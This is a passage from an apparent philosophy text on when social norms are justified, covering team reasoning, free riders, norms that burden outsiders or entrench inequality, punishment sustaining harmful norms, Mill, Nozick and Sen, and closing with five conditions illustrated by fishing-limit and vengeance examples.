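In theories of *team reasoning*, agents ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", the question they have asked so far. Each agent then does their part in carrying out the answer. The economist Robert Sugden and the game theorist Michael Bacharach developed such theories from an idea that David Hodgson published in 1967.

Sugden illustrates the idea with two footballers in the same team. One is about to pass, and both must choose left or right at the same moment without speaking. If both choose right, they have an 11% chance of scoring. If both choose left, they have a 10% chance, and if their choices differ, they have none. It seems obvious that both should choose right, but individual reasoning alone gives neither player a basis for expecting the other to do so. Right is better for the first player only if he thinks the second will choose it with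 a probability above 10/21, or about 48%, and the second player's choice depends in the same way on what he expects of the first. If they ask instead what they should do as a team, they can see immediately that both should choose right, because that gives the team its best chance of scoring.

In the contribution game, a team that wants the highest total will want everyone to give. A player who reasons as a member of the team then gives her 20, although she could gain 12 by keeping it. Sugden suggests reading Gauthier's theory as a kind of team reasoning in which the members choose the plan they would have agreed on in rational bargaining, rather than the one with the highest total. A constrained maximiser does her part only if she has enough assurance that the others will do theirs. A player who cared only about the team's total and didn't require this assurance would give 20 even when nobody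 else did, because her gift would raise the total by 12 while leaving her with 8.

It is hard to say when someone should think as a member of a group. Bacharach treated this largely as a matter of psychology. People are more likely to see themselves as a group when they notice that they have common interests that they can achieve only together. That may explain why many people cooperate, but it does not show that they ought to. The five firms in the earlier example could also ask what they should do as a team, and the answer would be to form a cartel at their customers' expense. People can also belong to several groups at once. A herder might think as a member of her family and add animals, or as a member of the village and hold back.

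One can reasonably require that the group's plan be fair to its members and not wrong outsiders, and that each member have good grounds to expect the rest to take part. But this requirement already relies on moral ideas like those behind fair play. A knave can understand the team's question and still ask his own instead. Team reasoning is more persuasive for the footballers, because neither of them could gain by letting the other down.

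### What the knave means for the main argument

The main argument does not depend on answering the knave, because its conclusion is that certain norms are desirable, and a norm of giving can be desirable even if one player has no reason of his own to keep it. The knave may agree that such a norm is desirable. He would most like a norm that bound only the others, but if the choice is between a norm that someone enforces on everybody and no norm, he gains from enforcement as long as his share of its cost is less than 12.

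Knaves do affect premise 5, because a norm may need sanctions if there are many knaves. Suppose everyone else gives as long as this leaves them with more than 20. With one knave in a group of four, the other three get 24 each and keep giving. The group loses 12 compared with full cooperation. With two knaves, the other two would get only 16 each, so they stop giving, and the group loses all 48 it could have gained.

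If 10% of people are knaves and groups form at random, about 29% of groups have exactly one knave, 5% have more, and the average loss is about 6. If 30% are knaves, about 41% of groups have exactly one, 35% have more, and the average loss is nearly 22. In the earlier example, inspecting each player half the time deterred all free riding and cost the group 20. Inspections would therefore waste resources in the first population and be barely worthwhile in the second.

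The number of knaves is hard to determine. Some of the players who gave nothing by the end of Fehr and Gächter's games without penalties may have been knaves from the start, but others had probably stopped giving because they saw people free ride. Penalties aimed at a few knaves might have kept those who had stopped contributing from doing so.

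## Which norms the argument justifies

A group without knaves can still have a norm it should not have. The cartel of five firms described earlier solves its members' prisoner's dilemma, but it costs their customers 3,200, twice what the firms gain. Premise 6 supports promoting the common good by permissible means, so we need to know whose good counts and which means are permissible.

### Norms that burden other people

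The five firms together gain 1,600 from their norm, but the norm produces a net loss of 1,600 when their customers are counted too. Similarly, a code of silence among thieves, or a guild's rule of teaching its trade only to its members' sons, benefits the members but produces a net loss when outsiders are included. The argument must therefore cover everyone a norm affects, including people who never agreed to it and may not have heard of it.

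Coleman distinguished the *targets* of a norm, whose actions it restricts, from its *beneficiaries*, who gain from the restriction. A norm is *conjoint* if these are the same people and *disjoint* if they are different people. The cartel example shows that we also need to look for people who are neither targets nor beneficiaries.

| Norm | Targets | Beneficiaries | Others who lose |
|---|---|---|---|
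| Everyone gives to the common pool | The four players | The four players | Nobody |
| No smoking indoors | Smokers | Non-smokers | Nobody |
| Firms keep prices up | The firms | The firms | Customers |
| Only high castes may enter a trade | Low castes | High castes in the trade | Customers who would have hired someone else |

Disjoint norms can be fair. If ten people in a room each lose 3 from someone's smoke, and the smoker would lose 5 by stepping outside, a ban produces a net gain of 25. The smoker does not gain, so mutual advantage cannot justify the ban. The case for it is that his smoke harms the others, as the factory's does, and that stepping outside burdens him little.

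But a disjoint norm may show only that its beneficiaries had the means to impose it. Opp notes that, in Coleman's theory, people with more time and money can sanction others more effectively, for example by hiring lawyers or organising protests. *Cultural evolution from the producers' standpoint* points out that particular people reformulate and uphold norms, and may benefit when others adopt them. In the computer simulations of *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, a minority sometimes established a norm that was unfavourable to the majority, depending on how the population started out.

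### Norms of partiality

Ullmann-Margalit's norms of partiality keep an unequal arrangement stable. Suppose a landlord gets 80 a year from an estate and his tenants get 20 in total. If the tenants strike, each side gets 10. The tenants would lose 10 and the landlord 70, so a credible threat to strike might win the tenants a larger share, such as 40.

Sunstein lists several ways the favoured side can protect its position. The landlord could use force, share some of his income, hide how much he has, or persuade the tenants that they live better than their parents did. A norm of deference may work better than any of these. Once tenants think striking is wrong and expect their neighbours to despise anyone who does it, they can no longer credibly threaten to strike.

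This norm prevents waste, since a strike would leave the two sides with 20 in total instead of 100. It might seem to satisfy premise 5 if we compare it only with having no norm, but dividing the income 60 to 40 could also prevent strikes. Anyone who defends an unequal norm has to compare it with fairer norms that would solve the same problem, as well as with the disorder that might follow if people abandoned it without replacing it.

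Ullmann-Margalit thought that norms of partiality could disguise an exercise of power, because they seem impersonal. She denied that the people who benefit need to plan this. Piper objected that this left Ullmann-Margalit with no explanation of how such norms arise. This is a good objection, but the tenants' complaint against the norm is equally strong whether someone designed it or it arose by accident.

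Sunstein doubts that property and inheritance, her main examples, are clear cases. Property can solve a prisoner's dilemma, since nobody will plant a field if anyone may harvest it, and he thinks inheritance can be understood in the same way. This is a good defence of a rule against taking other people's crops, which helps everyone who farms, even on a small plot, but a poor defence of a rule that leaves one family with nearly all the land.

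Even if the tenants say they accept the norm, that is weak evidence that it is fair. Disadvantaged people sometimes come to prefer the circumstances they are stuck in, which Elster and Sen studied as *adaptive preferences*. Sunstein cites the historian Gordon Wood, who wrote that many ordinary people in pre-revolutionary America accepted their own lowliness. Other people object privately but keep quiet for fear of the consequences, which the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*. The tenants' acceptance would be better evidence if they knew the alternatives and could safely refuse.

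### From function to justification

People often defend an old norm by saying it must exist for a reason. Functional explanations in social science, which explain a norm by what it does for society, can encourage this defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the economist George Akerlof's 1976 account of sharecropping. A worker on a fixed wage gains nothing by working harder, but a worker who gets half the crop gains 5 by adding 10 to the harvest, so the farm produces more.

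Elster's point that norms usually don't emerge because of their benefits applies to sharecropping too. People may have adopted it because they foresaw the larger harvests, or farms that used it may have survived while others failed. Without evidence of either, the benefit may be a coincidence. Coleman objected that functional explanations assume a society is well organised, when a social theory should explain how it came to be so.

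Even a correct functional explanation of a norm would not justify it. Sharecropping might be the best way to get a large harvest from a landlord's field, but that would not show that the landlord should own the field. Coleman complained that theories which treat people as mere products of their society's norms cannot morally distinguish Germany under Hitler from Switzerland. A norm can help keep a society running even when the society would be better if it changed.

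In their *Introduction* to a book on how norms emerge, Hechter and Opp describe a more cautious theory. It predicts that the norms that do appear are likely to be useful, but not that every useful norm will appear. They report that critics find even this too optimistic, because it fails to predict duels, feuds and vendettas.

Harmful norms last partly because removing them is a public good. Posner and Rasmusen (1999), in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, point out that everyone benefits when a bad norm disappears, no matter who removes it. Each person would therefore rather leave the work to others. For the same reason, a society may create too few new norms while keeping too many harmful old ones.

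### Punishment can support almost any norm

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, gave a more general reason to distrust established norms. They studied how behaviour evolves and found that almost any rule can last, whether or not it benefits the group, if people punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish.

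Suppose a village of 100 people requires everyone to burn grain worth 5 each year. The villagers shun anyone who refuses, and anyone who won't join in the shunning. A shunned person loses 30, and each villager who shuns someone loses 1 in trade. Each villager therefore does better to burn the grain and lose 5 than to refuse and lose 30, and better to shun an offender and lose 1 than to be shunned and lose 30. Nobody gains by breaking the rule alone, yet the village destroys grain worth 500 every year. The incentives would be the same if the grain went into a store that saved the village from famine.

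The result does not mean that every possible norm will appear. Henrich and Boyd (2001) report that when punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, punishment can spread at first but never becomes more than moderately common. A rule as wasteful as grain burning lasts only if people keep punishing those who do not punish, and they may not do so reliably. Villagers may also notice that a neighbouring village without the rule is richer, and copy it or move there.

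Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested whether people would enforce a harmful norm. Groups of four played a contribution game for 20 rounds. In the game described earlier, each unit given pays 0.4 to every player. Abbink and colleagues reduced this to 0.25 in one version, so giving moved money around without creating any, and to 0.2 in another, so the group lost a fifth of what its members gave. Members could punish each other in only some of the groups.

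| Return to each player per unit given | Average gift without punishment | Average gift with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Of the 116 players who could punish, 83 did so at least once, and they mostly punished people who had given less than the others. At the lower return, players who could punish gave 2.7 more per round. The extra giving cost them an average of 0.2 × 2.7 × 20 = 10.8 each over the whole game, not counting losses from the punishments.

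The players mostly said they punished others for the sake of fairness or to increase contributions. To test for a shared norm, Abbink and colleagues showed 115 people the instructions for the version with a return of 0.2 and asked how appropriate each possible gift was. They paid people for matching the most common answer, to encourage them to report what they thought others believed. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group.

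The players may have applied a good norm in a situation where it did harm. If four people give 20 each, they each end up with 32 at a return of 0.4 but only 16 at a return of 0.2, and "everyone should give a fair share" sounds equally reasonable in both cases. Abbink and colleagues could not rule out that some players had a personal moral commitment to giving, regardless of what others thought. There was also some evidence that the norm weakens with experience. People who had seen 19 rounds of a game without punishment were less critical of giving nothing than people who judged the first round. But among people who saw games with punishment, those who saw more punishment were more critical of giving nothing, so punishment may help to sustain a harmful norm.

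### The tyranny of opinion

A norm can also be objectionable even when most people gain from it. In *On Liberty*, Mill warned of a tyranny of prevailing opinion, in which society uses disapproval to make everyone live the same way. He thought people easily mistake their own tastes for rules that everybody should follow. Since nobody is infallible and different ways of living suit different people, a society needs "experiments of living" to discover better ones. A norm that prevents such experiments may do unnoticed damage, because nobody sees the alternative.

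Mill thought that we may avoid someone whose way of life we dislike, and warn our friends about him, but should not set out to punish him for faults that concern only himself. This line is hard to draw when many people act at once. Suppose a shopkeeper stops going to church and all 200 of his customers decide to shop elsewhere. Each of them has only exercised their own freedom, but together they have ruined him. Mill's distinction still has some use here, because it implies that customers would be wrong to organise a boycott to force him back to church, or to shun anyone who keeps buying from him.

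Posner and Rasmusen recall that the judge James Fitzjames Stephen criticized Mill for giving too much weight to law and too little to norms. Stephen also argued that morality depends on people's aversion to bad conduct, so a society that gave up social pressure would weaken morality itself. He was right about norms against cruelty and fraud, but Mill accepted pressure in such cases because the conduct harms others. They disagreed about conduct that concerns only the person who engages in it. Premises 2 and 3 give no reason for a norm there, because they apply only when people affect one another or depend on one another's choices, so defenders of a norm about private life need a different argument.

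### Rights as constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that rights limit what we may do to people, even for a good purpose. Suppose a mob will kill five people unless a sheriff hangs an innocent man. If the goal were to minimize violations of rights, the sheriff should hang him, since one violation is better than five. Nozick thought of rights as *side constraints*, which means the sheriff must not violate the man's rights even to prevent more violations by others. Like Rawls, he stressed that people are separate, so hanging one man for the sake of the others uses him.

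It seems strange to forbid one violation of rights that would prevent five, if such violations are so terrible. Nozick answered that a constraint expresses the idea that people are not tools for others to use, and that we do not respect this idea by using fewer people. His answer is convincing in the sheriff's case, but much less so if a small violation would save a whole city. Nozick left open whether constraints hold when following them would lead to a moral catastrophe.

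A second reply concerns which rights people have. Nozick thought people's rights over their property could be so strong that taxing their earnings was on a par with forced labour. On that view, a group may not compel a player to give 20 to the common pool, even if she ends up with 32. But rules of property are norms too, and they also restrict what people may do. If the argument for norms helps to justify property, it may justify some limits on property for the same reasons. One can therefore accept a firm constraint against killing the innocent without accepting one against taxes. Premise 6 leaves room for constraints by requiring permissible means, but it does not specify which constraints there are.

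### Sen's two readers and one book

So far, the Pareto principle has seemed the safest standard for judging a norm, because a Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off. In 1970, Sen showed that even this principle can conflict with a small amount of personal liberty. In his example, a prude and a libertine are the two possible readers of a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, because he thinks it would do the prude good.

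| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The libertine reads it |
| The libertine | The prude reads it | The libertine reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen assumed that a liberal society lets each person decide whether he himself reads a book. Three comparisons follow:

1. If the choice is between the prude reading it and nobody reading it, the prude should decide. Nobody reading it is therefore better.
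2. If the choice is between the libertine reading it and nobody reading it, the libertine should decide. The libertine reading it is therefore better.
3. Both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it. By the Pareto principle, the prude reading it is therefore better.

These judgements form a cycle in which every outcome is worse than some other outcome. If each man decides for himself, the prude leaves the book alone and the libertine reads it, though both would prefer the reverse. A norm that required prudes to read the book and forbade libertines to do so would give both men an outcome they prefer, but it would be absurdly intrusive.

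One reply is that the two men could make a contract in which the prude agrees to read the book if the libertine does not, since liberty includes the freedom to make such agreements. Sen answered that someone would have to spy on the men to make sure they kept the contract. He also pointed out that a man may want an outcome without wanting to trade away control of his own reading to get it.

Nozick replied that rights do not rank outcomes. People first exercise their rights, and society then chooses among the possibilities that remain. This avoids the cycle, but the libertine still ends up with the book even though both men would prefer a different outcome. Nozick chose liberty and accepted a result that violates the Pareto principle.

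A third reply suits the argument for norms better. The argument is about people's interests, not their preferences, and it is doubtful that a stranger's reading a novel makes the prude's life worse. If it does not, the intrusive norm is not a Pareto improvement in the two people's interests. The conflict could return if one person's private conduct damaged another's life, but then the conduct would no longer be purely private.

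### Five conditions

These objections suggest five conditions that a norm should meet before the argument can justify it.

- *There is a real conflict.* Premises 2 to 4 apply only if people's separate choices harm others or leave the group with a worse outcome than it could have had. Dislike of how someone else lives is not enough.
- *The norm brings a net gain after enforcement costs.* Premise 5 requires this. The costs include watching and punishing people, mistaken punishments, lost options and losses to outsiders.
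- *No milder means works as well.* If a promise would solve the problem, a fine adds to the costs in premise 5 without adding any benefit. Social pressure is not always milder than a fine, since losing all one's friends can be worse than losing $50.
- *Those affected could reasonably accept their burdens.* This is part of what makes a means permissible under premise 6. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a similar test in 1998, which compares each person's complaint against a rule with the complaints that others would have against the alternatives.
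- *People can revise the norm.* Interests, technology and the number of people involved can all change, so a norm that once satisfied premise 5 may stop doing so.

The fourth condition leaves the most room for disagreement. People who combine gains and losses differently will also disagree about some close cases under the second condition. But in clear cases, the conditions still distinguish norms the argument justifies from those it doesn't.

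Suppose five boats share a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each year's fishing doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Without a norm that limits the catch, the boats take 90% of the fish each year. They catch 90 tonnes in the first year, 18 in the second and 3.6 in the third, or about 112 in total. If each boat takes at most 10 tonnes a year, they catch 50 tonnes every year, or 150 over three years, and the stock recovers to 100 tonnes each year. Weighing the catch at the dock might cost as much as 2 tonnes of fish are worth each year, which still leaves a large gain. The boats' customers also get more fish.

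The fishers could begin by publishing each boat's catch and add small fines only if some boats continued to take too much. Equal shares are a reasonable starting point, though a family with no other income might have a claim to a larger share than a family that also owns a farm. The limit also burdens outsiders if it keeps them off the lake. They have little to complain about if there is another lake nearby, but their complaint is serious if they would go hungry without access to this one.

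The fishers must also be able to change the limit. If disease slows the growth of the fish, so that the remaining stock grows by only half each year, a catch of 50 tonnes leaves 75 for the second year and 37.5 for the third, too little for another catch of 50. They would have to reduce the total catch to about 33 tonnes. If they instead set a limit of 5 tonnes each while the fish were still doubling, the extra fish left in the water would not increase next year's stock, because the lake would be full anyway. The fishers would benefit only from a higher price, so they would be acting as a cartel.

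An honour rule that requires a family to avenge a killing may once have addressed a real conflict. Suppose that a region without courts would have 10 killings a year if nobody took revenge. Fear of revenge reduces these to 4, but revenge itself adds 3, so the rule saves 3 lives a year. Later the region gets reliable courts, which by themselves reduce killings to 2. If families still carry out 3 revenge killings a year, the total is 5, and the rule now adds 3 deaths a year. It therefore fails the second condition, and the courts are a milder means that works better.

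Such a rule could be impermissible even when it saved lives. If a victim's family may kill the murderer's brother in revenge, the brother can reasonably object that he did nothing wrong. The avenger may also have little choice. Posner and Rasmusen note that Corsicans ostracised anyone unwilling to avenge an injury. This ostracism also makes the rule hard to revise, because a man who argues against vengeance looks like a coward who wants to escape his duty.

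Other norms can add to this difficulty. *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* (2026) describes how people who break two restrictive norms about women's purity may suffer a harsher penalty than the two separate penalties combined. If the penalty is 5 for breaking either norm alone but 15 for breaking both, a woman who has already broken one faces a further penalty of 10, rather than 5, for breaking the other.

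Posner and Rasmusen think bad norms should sometimes disappear slowly. Vengeance declined as legal methods of preventing crime improved, and they argue that anarchy would have followed if it had collapsed before police and courts could replace it.
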